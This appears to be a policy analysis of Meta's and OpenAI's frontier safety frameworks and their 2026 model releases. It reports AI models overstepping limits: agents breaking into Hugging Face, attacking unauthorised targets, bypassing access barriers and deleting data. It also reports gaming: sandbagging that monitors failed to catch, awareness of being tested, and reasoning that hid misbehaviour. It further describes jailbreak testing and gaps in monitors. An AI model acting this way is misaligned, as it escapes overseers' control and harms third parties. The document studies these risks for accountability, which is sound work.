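The high rating for chemical and biological risk rested partly on 44 tasks that Meta developed with the company Faculty. The tasks represent steps where a real attacker would probably fail without help. Experts wrote a marking scheme for each task, and Meta called a model's answers "possibly enabling" if they earned at least half the points on average. Testers used a version of Muse Spark built to be helpful without restriction, but it still often refused, so they jailbroke it. Its answers met the "possibly enabling" threshold on 10 of 15 chemical tasks, 8 of 16 biological tasks and 12 of 13 operational tasks, such as planning an attack. The tested version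 had no tools or internet access, so users might get more from the model than the testers did.

Experts disagreed about how well a model must do on such tasks before it makes a real attack easier. Meta could not rule out that its model would do so, and it rated the model high, just as it would have after a positive finding. It gave this rating even though one freely downloadable model had done about as well, reaching the mark on 8, 9 and 12 tasks. A company that wanted to rate its model lower could have cited that comparison.

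With safeguards in place, Meta's chatbot refused 98% of the BioTIER prompts. It also refused more than 92% under each of five jailbreaks, far above the framework's minimum. Meta added monitoring for persistent misuse, rated the residual risk "moderate or lower" and released the model in the chatbot.

The published evidence for that second rating is weaker than it looks from the percentages, because all five jailbreaks were fixed templates, whereas a real attacker would adapt to each refusal. In a separate test of general harmful requests, an attacker that adapted over several messages succeeded against Muse Spark 44.6% of the time, compared with 37.6% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and 31.7% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. That test didn't cover weapons or include the chatbot's additional filters, so it doesn't prove that the biological safeguards would fail. But under the framework, testers are supposed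 to assume state-of-the-art attacks, and Meta left testing the biological safeguards against adaptive attacks for future work.

For loss of control, outsiders can't tell whether Meta chose its limit before or after seeing Muse Spark's score, because Meta published the framework only when the model was ready. On Agentic Misalignment, a test of harmful behaviour by AI agents, Muse Spark acted harmfully in 47.7% of cases, while GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored zero. The framework gives 50% as an illustrative maximum, and Meta described the behaviour as within acceptable thresholds.

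Muse Spark also often recognised that it was being tested. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found the highest rate of this awareness it had observed. In a follow-up, Meta found evidence that the awareness affected the model's behaviour in 3 of 20 evaluations. None of these 3 covered dangerous capabilities or was used in the launch decision.

Meta rated Muse Spark's cyberattack risk as moderate without relying on safeguards, because the model completed none of the ten full network attacks it was tested on. Irregular's *Assessing Meta's Muse Spark Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* likewise found that the model could perform single steps of an attack but could not yet complete one from end to end.

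### Later Muse models

About three months later, Meta could no longer rule out a high cyber rating. Its *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026), dated 9 July, accompanied a release to outside developers, who could connect the model to their own software and tools. The new version solved 92.9% of the hacking challenges in Cybench at the first attempt, up from 65.4%, though it still almost never completed a full attack scenario. Meta added safeguards designed for the wider access and again rated the residual risk moderate or lower. The model's score on Agentic Misalignment fell to 1.1%.

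Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety and Preparedness Report* says that Meta reused the safeguards it had validated for the original Muse Spark in Muse Spark Contemplating, a version that reasons for longer. This saves effort, but it works only if those safeguards are still strong enough for a more capable model.

On 12 October, Meta released its more capable Muse Wonder models to developers and to subscribers of its coding product (Meta, *Muse Wonder*, 2026). In a model card, Meta again reported that it could not rule out high chemical and biological risk without safeguards, and judged the risk moderate or lower with them. Meta said that a full report with more safety evaluations would be available "soon" (Pogorelec, *Meta outlines Muse Wonder safeguards for AI agents acting on your behalf*, 2026). The framework allows this delay, since it requires a report only "in a timely manner in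 connection with the deployment". But people outside the company could not examine the full case for the release when it happened.

### The same officers at both checkpoints

Having the same officers rate the unprotected model and judge its safeguards has some advantages. They know which dangers the safeguards have to address, and it is clear who is responsible if they get it wrong. But their first rating determines how much work is needed before release, and at the second checkpoint they judge whether the work they oversaw was good enough.

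The Chief AI Officer also supervises the Director, and Meta says elsewhere in the framework that deployment needs the Chief AI Officer's approval. Anyone in that job has strong reasons to want a model released. Alexandr Wang held it in April 2026, when Kahn (2026), in *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang*, called Muse Spark a "bellwether" for Mark Zuckerberg's multibillion-dollar investment in AI.

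For Muse Spark, the officers consulted Meta's legal, policy, risk and compliance teams, and the review ended with a sign-off on the risk ratings. Such reviewers can catch mistakes and make a bad decision harder to justify, but they have no veto under the framework. The governance section of the July report on Muse Spark 1.1 doesn't name the decision-makers, so readers can't tell who made the decision or whether anyone disagreed.

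Meta also requires a risk review for launches across the company, which is meant to show that risks are sufficiently mitigated and safeguards are in place. This is the closest thing to an independent check before release, but the framework doesn't specify who runs it or whether they can overrule the Chief AI Officer. The internal governance function reviews risk management periodically, so it may find a mistake only after the model is released. The board of directors oversees product and regulatory compliance but has no stated role in individual releases. The EU Code's model arrangement would give the checking role to an executive who doesn't run the risky activity. Meta's Director might fit that description, but reports to the Chief AI Officer.

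Meta has a general whistleblower policy and says it is developing a further protocol for violations of the framework. The new protocol will let employees report violations confidentially or anonymously, with protection from retaliation. Reports will go to the internal governance function and to the two officers, who may be the subject of the complaint. These officers also confirm any changes to the framework, including to the thresholds they apply.

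## OpenAI's Preparedness Framework: two reports, an advisory group and a final decision by leadership

At Meta, the two officers who rate a model can also approve its release. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, first published in December 2023 and overhauled in April 2025, separates these jobs. A panel of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group assesses the model and its safeguards, and the chief executive or a designee decides whether to release the model.

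### The scorecard of 2023

OpenAI called the first version of the framework a beta. It assigned the technical work to a Preparedness team, which ran evaluations, forecast risks and reported regularly to the Safety Advisory Group. OpenAI scored each category of risk as low, medium, high or critical, both before and after mitigation.

OpenAI could release a model only if its post-mitigation score was medium or below, and could develop it further only if that score was high or below. If mitigations lowered a model's score from critical to high, for example, OpenAI could keep working on it but not release it. OpenAI noted in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that it had published findings under the framework with releases such as GPT-4o and o1.

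This rule was simple to apply once OpenAI had the scores, but the second score was a poor measure of safety. In the change log of the 2025 version, OpenAI called rerunning capability tests on the safeguarded model a "flawed approach". A low score may only show that the model has learned to refuse, and the score doesn't reflect monitoring, identity checks or account bans, which act on the user rather than the model.

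The 2025 version therefore replaced the second score with an assessment of each safeguard. It also dropped the terms "low" and "medium", which OpenAI said "were not operationally involved" in its work. But "medium" had marked the limit for release, as Fortune (2025) pointed out. The new test is whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. This test is closer to what matters, but it's harder for outsiders to tell whether a model has passed.

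### High and Critical capabilities

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) counts a harm as severe if it kills or seriously injures thousands of people, or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. It sets two capability thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three areas. A High capability significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm. A Critical capability creates a kind of threat with no ready precedent.

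| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Gives people with basic technical training meaningful help in creating known threats | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can carry out the full process of making a biological threat without human intervention |
| Cybersecurity | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automates finding and exploiting useful vulnerabilities | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human intervention, or plans and executes new kinds of attack given only a broad goal |
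| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant | Does research as a superhuman scientist would, or speeds up progress to five times its 2024 rate for several months |

For biological and chemical weapons, OpenAI measures "help" against the tools available in 2021. This baseline stays fixed as AI improves, so OpenAI can't rate a model below High just because rival chatbots already give the same help. Anthropic's 2023 policy also excluded rival language models from the comparison, but with a fixed year, nobody has to decide which newer tools count.

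OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework in 2025, saying it would address persuasion through its usage policies and investigations of misuse. It also moved nuclear and radiological weapons to a list of "research categories", which also includes sandbagging and a model's ability to undermine its safeguards. OpenAI studies these dangers but has set no High or Critical thresholds for them.

The rating determines which safeguards OpenAI needs and when. Every model rated High needs strong security during development, mainly to prevent theft and tampering. OpenAI must also have safeguards against misuse before it releases a model with High biological or cyber capability. Before staff use a model with High cyber capability on a large scale inside the company, OpenAI needs safeguards against the model itself acting harmfully. For High self-improvement capability, the framework's table lists only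 security controls.

Critical models need safeguards during development, even if OpenAI doesn't plan to release them. In April 2025 the company had not yet specified those safeguards, so the rule in all three areas was to "halt further development" until it did.

### The Capabilities Report

Suppose OpenAI has a new model that seems unusually good at troubleshooting laboratory work. Before deploying it, staff run automated tests, which OpenAI calls "scalable evaluations". Each test has an "indicative threshold", a score set in advance as a sign that the model may have reached High or Critical capability. OpenAI relies on these tests because it now improves models too often to run a long expert study each time.

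The testers should approximate what a capable attacker could get from the model. They use a version that almost never refuses on safety grounds, the most powerful settings, and the best available scaffolds (software that helps a model use tools and work through long tasks). If OpenAI plans to release the weights, the testers should also retrain the model, as an attacker could.

The results go into a Capabilities Report, with anything that affects how to interpret them. The Safety Advisory Group then has three main options:

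- Conclude that the model has crossed a threshold, and recommend the corresponding safeguards.
- Conclude that it has not, and recommend no further action.
- Ask for a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study, testing by human experts or an outside evaluation.

The group makes a "holistic judgment" that covers the quality of the tests as well as the scores, so it could decide that a model above an indicative threshold lacks the capability. This is sensible if a test turns out to be too easy, but it gives the group more discretion than Meta's cyber rule, under which a model that does well on the simple challenges has a high rating until harder tests show that it lacks the capability.

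### The Safeguards Report

If the group concludes that the model has High biological capability, staff need to show that the safeguards are good enough. They first list the plausible ways severe harm could happen in the planned deployment. For each, they choose safeguards, a way to measure how well each safeguard works, and a minimum result.

The Safeguards Report must match each route to harm with its safeguards, describe how effective they are, assess the residual risk and note any limitations in the information.

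OpenAI considers the risk from malicious users separately from the risk that a model causes harm on its own. For malicious users, it can argue that they won't be able to get the dangerous help, that monitoring will stop them before they do too much harm, or that only trustworthy people will have access. For the model itself, it can argue that the model cannot act independently for long enough to cause harm, reliably follows human values or instructions, works under effective supervision, or lacks the access it would need.

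Each argument needs different evidence. For refusals, OpenAI might measure how often red-teamers get past them for a given amount of effort. For monitoring, it might measure how many accounts a tester can create before anyone notices, or how long staff take to fix a new jailbreak. OpenAI calls these examples illustrative and gives no minimum results. Meta, by contrast, gives illustrative limits for refusals, so readers can see that they are lenient.

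OpenAI expects most releases to need few new safeguards because it can reuse ones it has already tested, as Meta did for Muse Spark Contemplating. In both cases, the reused safeguards may not be enough for a more capable model.

### From advice to decision

The Safety Advisory Group reads both reports and judges whether the residual risk is low enough. It considers what the model can do, how that could lead to severe harm, how well the safeguards work, and how much risk already exists because other companies have released similar models. It can then do one of three things:

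- Find that the safeguards are sufficient and recommend deployment.
- Ask for further evaluation of the safeguards.
- Find that they are insufficient, and recommend better ones or a different kind of deployment.

For the laboratory model, the third option might mean stronger filters or access only for vetted biologists. OpenAI wants the group's recommendations to be as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while reducing the risk. As at Meta, the list does not include a simple "do not release" option. A model that never gets a favourable recommendation could stay in review indefinitely, unless leadership intervenes.

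"Leadership" here means the chief executive or that person's designee, who can approve or reject the group's recommendations. Leadership also accepts any residual risk and makes the "go/no-go" decision, and it can do so without the group taking part. OpenAI explains that the group has no power to "filibuster", so a slow or divided group cannot block a release by failing to reach a conclusion. The same provision would let a chief executive who wants a quick release go ahead without the group's advice.

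The group isn't independent of the leadership it advises, which appoints its members for one-year terms and can reappoint them. Leadership also appoints the chair, who makes any final decision for the group. Members who expect to be overruled or replaced might soften their advice. Still, OpenAI must document the group's decision and reasoning, so there would be a record if an executive ignored a warning. Employees can also ask for a summary of the test results and recommendations, with some limits for sensitive information.

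The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board can review the leadership's decisions and demand reports. The board can reverse a decision or require a different course. Meta's framework gives no one above its Chief AI Officer a power this strong. But OpenAI can release a model without the committee's prior approval, so the public may already have used the model by the time the committee steps in.

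For major releases, OpenAI promises to publish its test results and its reasons for deployment. If one of these models is past the High threshold, it also promises to publish information about safeguards. It doesn't promise to disclose whether the leadership followed the group's advice. OpenAI arranges outside testing if it thinks a model warrants it and good testers are available, though in November 2026 it began a pilot of embedded outside assessors.

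### When the evidence is incomplete

OpenAI treats any one round of testing as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on what a model can do, because people keep finding better ways to use models after their release. If a model may be sandbagging (deliberately underperforming), testers should find a method that overcomes this or use a cautious upper estimate of how it would perform without sandbagging. Staff should start work on safeguards when a model seems likely to cross a threshold, without waiting for the advisory group's formal conclusion.

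The 2025 framework has no explicit rule for cases where evaluators cannot rule out that a model has reached a capability threshold. The advisory group can request a deep dive but doesn't have to, even when automated tests suggest that a model is near the Critical threshold. The framework also doesn't specify how to treat the model during the deep dive.

In practice, OpenAI has been more cautious than this wording requires. By December 2025 it was planning as though new models could pose a "high" risk (Coulton, 2025, *OpenAI: Planning as Though New AI Models Can Pose 'High' Risk*). In May 2026 it published a companion document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how it complies with the EU Code and California's law. In it, OpenAI says it has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out, "even in the absence of direct evidence", and gives this as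 an example of a safety margin. In August 2026 it announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a model it had not yet released.

The companion document also explains that a model that fails an easy test probably lacks the dangerous ability, but a model that passes may still be unable to carry out a real attack. As models improve, they pass more of the easy tests, so OpenAI will more often be unable to either confirm a dangerous capability or rule one out. It then matters a great deal whether OpenAI assumes the capability is present. The document says OpenAI has done so "out of an abundance of caution", which is weaker than a commitment to keep doing it.

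### If a rival releases a dangerous model first

The 2025 version added a clause about competitors. If another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower the safeguards it requires in that area. It must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, and it sets itself three further conditions:

- Lowering the safeguards must not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
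- OpenAI must publicly acknowledge the change.
- Its safeguards must remain more protective than the other developer's, and it must share information to support that claim.

Fortune reported that the clause could allow the release of a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one. The clause is narrower, since it adjusts the level of safeguards but still requires them. Experts disagreed about the revision as a whole, and several praised OpenAI for publishing it voluntarily.

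A clause like this could encourage a race to lower standards. Companies that expect to match a careless rival have less reason to maintain their own standards, and a reason to look for evidence that another company has already lowered its standards. OpenAI says the third condition is meant to prevent such a race, and it would work between two companies that both follow the clause. The company with stronger safeguards could weaken them towards its rival's level, but the rival could not use the more careful company's safeguards to justify weakening its own.

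The condition gives much less protection when the rival has hardly any safeguards. If somebody publishes the weights of a dangerous model with no protection, almost any filter is "more protective". The decision then depends on whether OpenAI would be adding to the overall risk, which OpenAI judges for itself. It could reasonably argue that one more source of help makes little difference when the first is free to download. If several companies argued this in turn, the total risk could still rise.

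OpenAI can also take rivals into account without using the clause. The Safety Advisory Group already considers the risk from other companies' models, among other factors, when it decides whether safeguards are sufficient. If the group accepted weaker safeguards for that reason, OpenAI would arguably not have changed its requirements, so it might not have to tell the public, which seems a bigger loophole than the clause itself.

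The companion document, which OpenAI presents as the public summary of its framework under the EU Code, has no equivalent clause. The Code makes no exception for a developer whose rivals are less careful, so OpenAI could find it difficult to rely on the clause for a model sold in Europe. The company's public position has also shifted towards cooperation. In August 2026 its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for tools to coordinate the pace of development "across labs and across countries" (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*).

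### The dispute over the Preparedness team

In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July, a few weeks after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI reportedly gave responsibility for areas such as biological and cyber risk to senior staff in existing teams, and described the change as streamlining before a public share sale (summarised in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*).

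OpenAI denied this. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson told Constantin. The spokesperson said the leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The Financial Times had not withdrawn its report when Constantin added this response on 18 August.

Both sides describe separate leaders for separate risks, but they disagree about whether this arrangement still amounts to a team. Constantin was concerned that no single team now had an overview of all the risks. OpenAI says that Jain has that overview and that the Safety Advisory Group still reviews every area.

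The reorganisation probably didn't violate the framework, because the 2025 version doesn't require a separate Preparedness team. The 2023 version gave that team specific duties, whereas the 2025 version assigns oversight to the advisory group and the leader of the safety organisation. But if the specialists who write the two reports work in teams that also build models or products, they may find it harder to deliver bad news. Neither account gives enough detail to tell whether they work in such teams.

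### The rewrite announced in August 2026

On 18 August 2026 OpenAI said it would change the framework again. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it said it would "evolve" the framework to bring monitoring, alignment and security together across training and deployment. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, used stronger wording, describing the change as a rewrite of a document that no longer fitted the systems OpenAI was building.

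The Hugging Face breach shows why this is needed. Most of the 2025 rules take effect when OpenAI deploys a model. OpenAI tests a model during development only if it forecasts that the model could pose a severe risk at that stage, and Pachocki said the company had underestimated the capabilities of the model that escaped. OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered most dangerous, and it was not monitoring that model. If a developer uses forecasts to choose what to monitor, a forecast that is too low also leaves it without the monitoring that would reveal the mistake.

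The April 2025 version still appears to be in force. OpenAI linked to it in *Path to Astra* on 1 September, when it designated Astra its first Critical model. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, uses the same categories and thresholds. It rates GPT-6.2 Astra and the related model Sol as Critical for cybersecurity and High for biological and chemical capability, and Astra alone as High for self-improvement, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). On 18 November, OpenAI described its safeguards for research, internal use and public release in *Managing frontier AI risk*, which covers much of what the August post said the framework should bring together.

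OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical. Instead, it seems to have specified the safeguards for its first Critical model in separate announcements. Announcements can be just as strict, but a company can adapt them to the model it wants to release more easily than it can adapt a rule it wrote beforehand.

The companion document may need updating too. In the May 2026 version, the highest cyber tier, Tier 3, has the same definition as the Critical threshold, and the EU Code requires at least one tier above the level a model has reached. Unless OpenAI has since defined a Tier 4, or included one in the unredacted framework it gives the AI Office, it has no higher cyber limit for judging its next model.

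## OpenAI's Astra models in 2026: strengthened, withheld, then released

Between August and November 2026, OpenAI used almost every option a developer has with one family of models. It treated a dangerous capability as present before its tests had confirmed it, and paused training. After adding safeguards and testing again, it released GPT-6 Astra with some functions restricted. It then cancelled the next version, an outcome its framework doesn't list, and released the one after that.

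| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI found | What it decided |
|---|---|---|
| July | Its agents had broken into Hugging Face during a test | Pause some research work, including two weeks of training |
| 7 August | It could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra | Pause Astra work that did not meet stricter controls, and delay release |
| 28 August | New requirements for the training environment were in place | Restart a large training run |
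| 1 September | Astra had reached the Critical cyber threshold | Prepare a release with restricted cyber functions |
| 3 September | The safeguards were sufficient | Release GPT-6 Astra |
| 28 September | GPT-6.1 Astra was worse at staying within its authority and reporting its actions | Cancel the October release |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra matched GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests | Release it, with added instructions in one product |

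### August: acting on preliminary evidence

On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a model it was still developing. It had reached this conclusion the night before, based on expert assessments and on internal tests from the previous few days, which indicated significant advances in coding and cybersecurity. It called the evidence preliminary and published no scores.

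OpenAI did not say that Astra had done any of the things that define a Critical model. The company was still running benchmarks and had only just scaled up its tests of the safeguards. It planned to work with government agencies and outside safety organisations but had no results from them to report.

OpenAI still acted much as it would have if the tests had been conclusive. It began moving Astra into isolated test environments with restricted access to networks and tools, and strengthened protection of the model's weights. It paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet the new controls. It also began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, including in training and testing.

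A White House official said OpenAI had "voluntarily informed the administration" of the delay, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Nothing in the official's statement suggests that the government took part in the decision.

The Preparedness Framework required OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI let work continue wherever the new controls were already in place. This arguably complied with the rule, since OpenAI announced the controls together with the finding and had not yet formally rated the model Critical. But a strict reader could object that OpenAI was still implementing some of those controls while development continued.

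### What OpenAI paused, and for how long

News reports often referred to a single two-week pause, but OpenAI described several overlapping ones in its August post, and OpenAI gave more detail on 1 September:

- Immediately after the Hugging Face breach, it stopped running its most advanced models in research clusters for any work that could execute code or use tools with access to the internet. It restored a restricted way to run code fairly quickly, then reviewed each type of work separately.
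- It paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful attempts, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. This included some of Astra's training.
- From 7 August it paused Astra work that fell short of the new controls. Eleven days later a "significant number" of these workloads were still waiting, and OpenAI was moving safety research to the new environments first.
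- It held back larger reinforcement learning runs for future versions of Astra. It restarted a large one on 28 August but was still holding back some smaller experiments on 1 September.

Some development continued during all of these pauses, including smaller-scale training under stricter controls. In its September account, OpenAI linked the two-week pause to the breach, which did not involve Astra. That pause, the best known, was therefore mainly a response to an accident, although the framework is supposed to identify dangers through testing before anything goes wrong.

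OpenAI estimated that the new monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models, though the figure varied widely between types of work. Detectors check the model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. These examine the model's actions and any available reasoning for signs of data theft, unauthorised access or attempts to defeat safeguards.

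OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system detecting concerning activity. For the most serious alerts, staff then have another 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity, which is a sensible way to handle incomplete evidence. But if both steps took the full time, a model could continue for about an hour, long enough for a fast agent to do a lot of damage.

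Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic said its own guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that might require such a pause. That claim is hard to reconcile with the incidents that summer in which an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations.

### The evidence for a Critical rating

By 1 September OpenAI had enough evidence to call Astra its first Critical model. It published most of the details two days later in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). The tests compared Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model that OpenAI had rated High for cybersecurity.

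| Test | Task | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber | Find and exploit flaws in real software and hardware | 34 of 226 | 86 of 226 |
| CyScenarioBench | Complete a long attack at least once | 6 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Sandbox Bench | Break software similar to that used in OpenAI's internal systems | 1 of 22 | 10 of 22 |
| SRE-Bench | Work out how a program functions without its source code, in up to four attempts | 68.7% | 99.2% |

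Astra also scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known flaws in a browser component into working attacks. OpenAI warned that this score was probably inflated because some of the flaws may have been in Astra's training data. In one case, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then recalled a different published one and used that.

OpenAI therefore built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended. Astra still did much better than Sol, and it found and exploited two flaws that nobody had previously reported. It couldn't have recalled those two from its training data, so finding them is much stronger evidence of a dangerous capability than its perfect score on the earlier version.

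OpenAI's experts then gave Astra a widely used browser and an operating system to attack in a laboratory. They supervised it for safety but could not offer ideas or direct its research. Astra took 29 hours to break out of the browser's protections. The experts then realised that their copy of the browser lacked some of the public version's defences, so they asked Astra to adapt its attack, which took another 12 hours. Astra also gained full control of the operating system within 12 hours.

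The outside evidence was less clear. Irregular, which ran FrontierCyber and CyScenarioBench, saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest FrontierCyber challenges. According to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, offensive use of the model could still pose "meaningful risk to real-world systems". The two sets of testers may have given Astra different amounts of time and computing power, or defined "hardened" differently.

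OpenAI could have used Irregular's result to argue that Astra was only High. OpenAI's definition of Critical refers to "many" hardened systems, and the published expert tests covered a browser and an operating system. The company chose the stricter rating, Critical, as a company should when a reasonable reading of the evidence puts a model over the threshold. That rating raised the standard that the safeguards had to meet but didn't prevent a release.

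### The biology and self-improvement ratings

OpenAI rated Astra High for biological and chemical capability. Astra passed the indicative thresholds on three of four laboratory-knowledge tests, although OpenAI was considering retiring two of those three as too easy.

One of the tests shows how much a rating can depend on how refusals are scored. It has 60 questions about practical knowledge that people usually gain only in a laboratory. Astra scored 63%, below the 80% threshold, partly because it declined to answer many of them. OpenAI then counted every refusal as correct, which raised the score to 90%. The true figure is probably between the two, but the higher one is the right choice for a pre-mitigation assessment.

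OpenAI assessed Astra for Critical biological capability using four tests of skills such as predicting how a change to a protein affects its function. Astra scored below the threshold on all four, and OpenAI concluded that it did not need to treat the model as Critical. That conclusion is uncertain because three of the tests were new and OpenAI called its thresholds preliminary. It had based the new tests' thresholds partly on a survey of 14 outside experts and said that setting them was difficult.

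OpenAI also found that Astra was below the High level for AI self-improvement. The model solved about 78% of a set of real research bugs that had taken experienced staff hours or days to fix. This score was below the indicative threshold.

These lower ratings are reliable only if Astra tried its best in the capability tests. When testers instructed Astra to underperform and hide it, OpenAI's monitors mostly failed to detect it. OpenAI concluded that if Astra tried to underperform covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably". There was no sign that Astra had done so in the capability tests. This weakness in monitoring matters more for the biology and self-improvement ratings than for cybersecurity, where the rating was already at its maximum.

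### Testing the safeguards against misuse

After rating Astra Critical, OpenAI had to address the risk that people would use the model for attacks and the risk that the model would take harmful actions nobody had asked for.

OpenAI trained Astra to resist jailbreaks to reduce misuse. On a set of cyber jailbreaks, the model refused 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Some of that gain may reflect the choice of attacks. OpenAI explains in the system card that its fixed jailbreak tests use prompts designed to defeat earlier models, so those models were bound to do badly. To check for this, it took half the prompts from an automated attacker that it had not used in Astra's training.

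Automated red-teaming then tested the model and its filters together. One part of this work alone used the equivalent of about 200,000 hours on an A100, an AI chip. The attackers could see the model's reasoning and the internal safeguard policies, which users can't. They found new jailbreaks that got the model to help develop attacks, and OpenAI added protections against them. Four private companies also tried to get past the safeguards. None found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria, which required it to unlock forbidden help without making the model much less capable.

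SecureBio tested the biological safeguards with BioTIER, the same set of prompts that Meta used. Astra refused 82.9% of the requests it should have refused, compared with 66.2% for Sol. Meta, whose framework gives 80% as an illustrative minimum, reported 98% for Muse Spark's chatbot. The two companies may have set up and scored the test differently, but the result suggests that Astra's biological safeguards had less room for error than its cyber safeguards.

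OpenAI also restricted who could use Astra's most advanced cyber functions. A small group of testers got them first, and wider access was to follow through Daybreak Blue, a programme for vetted security specialists. Astra completed 2.4% of requests to write a demonstration attack under the standard safeguards, compared with 92% under Daybreak Blue access. Defenders use these attacks to check whether a flaw is serious.

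The protection therefore depends heavily on OpenAI verifying who its users are. OpenAI lists compromised accounts among the threats it considers and requires individual Daybreak Blue users to turn on extra account security.

Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that Astra became available to a limited set of organisations on 3 September, and that paying ChatGPT customers and outside developers would get access "in the coming days". A limited release that lasts only a few days leaves little time to find problems before more people get access.

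### Testing whether the model would act on its own

The Hugging Face breach had shown that a model could cause harm without a malicious user. OpenAI therefore tested whether Astra would respect limits even when breaking them would help it finish a task. OpenAI ran these tests without the additional safeguards it uses in its products.

In one test, based on the type of task that led to the breach, models worked on extremely difficult hacking problems with a tempting but unauthorised target nearby. GPT-5.6 Sol, at its highest reasoning setting, attacked that target in 55.4% of cases, while Astra never did. In a milder test, models doing office work met a barrier, such as a denied request for access. Sol looked for a way round it 64% of the time and Astra 19%.

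OpenAI also replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff and had each model take the next step. An automated monitor flagged serious misbehaviour, such as deleting data without approval, 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol. At Astra's rate of 0.063%, a million similar tasks would produce about 630 serious flags. OpenAI warned that the rate was a better guide to internal risk than to what outside users would experience.

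These results are harder to trust because Astra seemed more aware than Sol that it was being tested. Its reasoning showed this awareness in 9.6% of the replayed tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol. Apollo Research, which had three days to test a nearly final version of Astra, found such awareness in about half of its samples at the highest setting. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment. OpenAI also compared the two models on the replayed tasks in which neither showed awareness, and Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol.

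The other problem is that Astra's written reasoning had become less informative. It was often shorter and more often left out evidence of misbehaviour, and Astra could control what it wrote much better than Sol could. When testers told Astra to avoid detection, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI identified misbehaviour in the replayed tasks partly by reading this reasoning, so less informative reasoning could reduce the number of flags even if the model's behaviour hadn't improved. The hacking test doesn't have this weakness because it measured what the models did.

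OpenAI clarified some of these limits only after the release. Its *Safety overview* (2026), published on 3 September, reported that Astra had received about half as many serious flags as Sol and described Astra's reduced monitorability. On 9 September, the company revised the system card to explain that an absence of failures in its tests "does not establish reliability across settings".

### The grounds for release

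OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group received the internal Safeguards Report and made a recommendation, and the company's leadership then determined that the safeguards were sufficient. OpenAI had already said publicly on 1 September that it considered them sufficient, while it was still running a new round of red-teaming. The release came only 27 days after OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical capability.

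The case for release was partly that Astra was more resistant to jailbreaks than Sol and more likely to stay within limits. It also relied on two safeguards. Only vetted users would get Astra's most advanced cyber functions, and a monitor similar to the one OpenAI uses internally would watch the model's actions and reasoning when customers gave it tools. The monitor could stop work that looked unauthorised.

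OpenAI disclosed gaps in the monitor. It runs alongside the model, so a harmful action may be complete before the monitor intervenes. It also can't automatically pause some requests from outside developers, because the system can't connect one request with the next.

OpenAI argued that alignment was the main protection and monitoring an additional one. That is reasonable, but the two protections are less independent than they appear, because some of the evidence for Astra's alignment came from the same kind of monitoring that had become less reliable. OpenAI's argument also relied largely on comparing Astra with Sol. Astra could behave much more safely than Sol and still pose a greater risk, because it could do far more damage on the rare occasions when it misbehaved.

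### What the UK institute found

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had found a more troubling pattern. Its results appeared in the system card on the day of release, so OpenAI presumably knew of them when it decided to go ahead with the release.

The institute placed Astra in simulations of difficult cybersecurity tests where earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to be available by accident. In 60 of 499 runs, or about 12%, Astra attacked outside software projects that were not part of its task. Because the runs were simulated, the attacks harmed no real projects. When the institute changed the instructions to rule out internet access more explicitly, the number fell to 2 of 500.

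OpenAI's own hacking test had produced no such attacks. The two tests tempted the model to do different things, so a zero in one is weak evidence about the other. The fall from 12% to 0.4% is encouraging because it suggests that clear instructions help a great deal. But users often give incomplete instructions, and in some runs Astra went ahead after asking for permission and receiving only automated replies.

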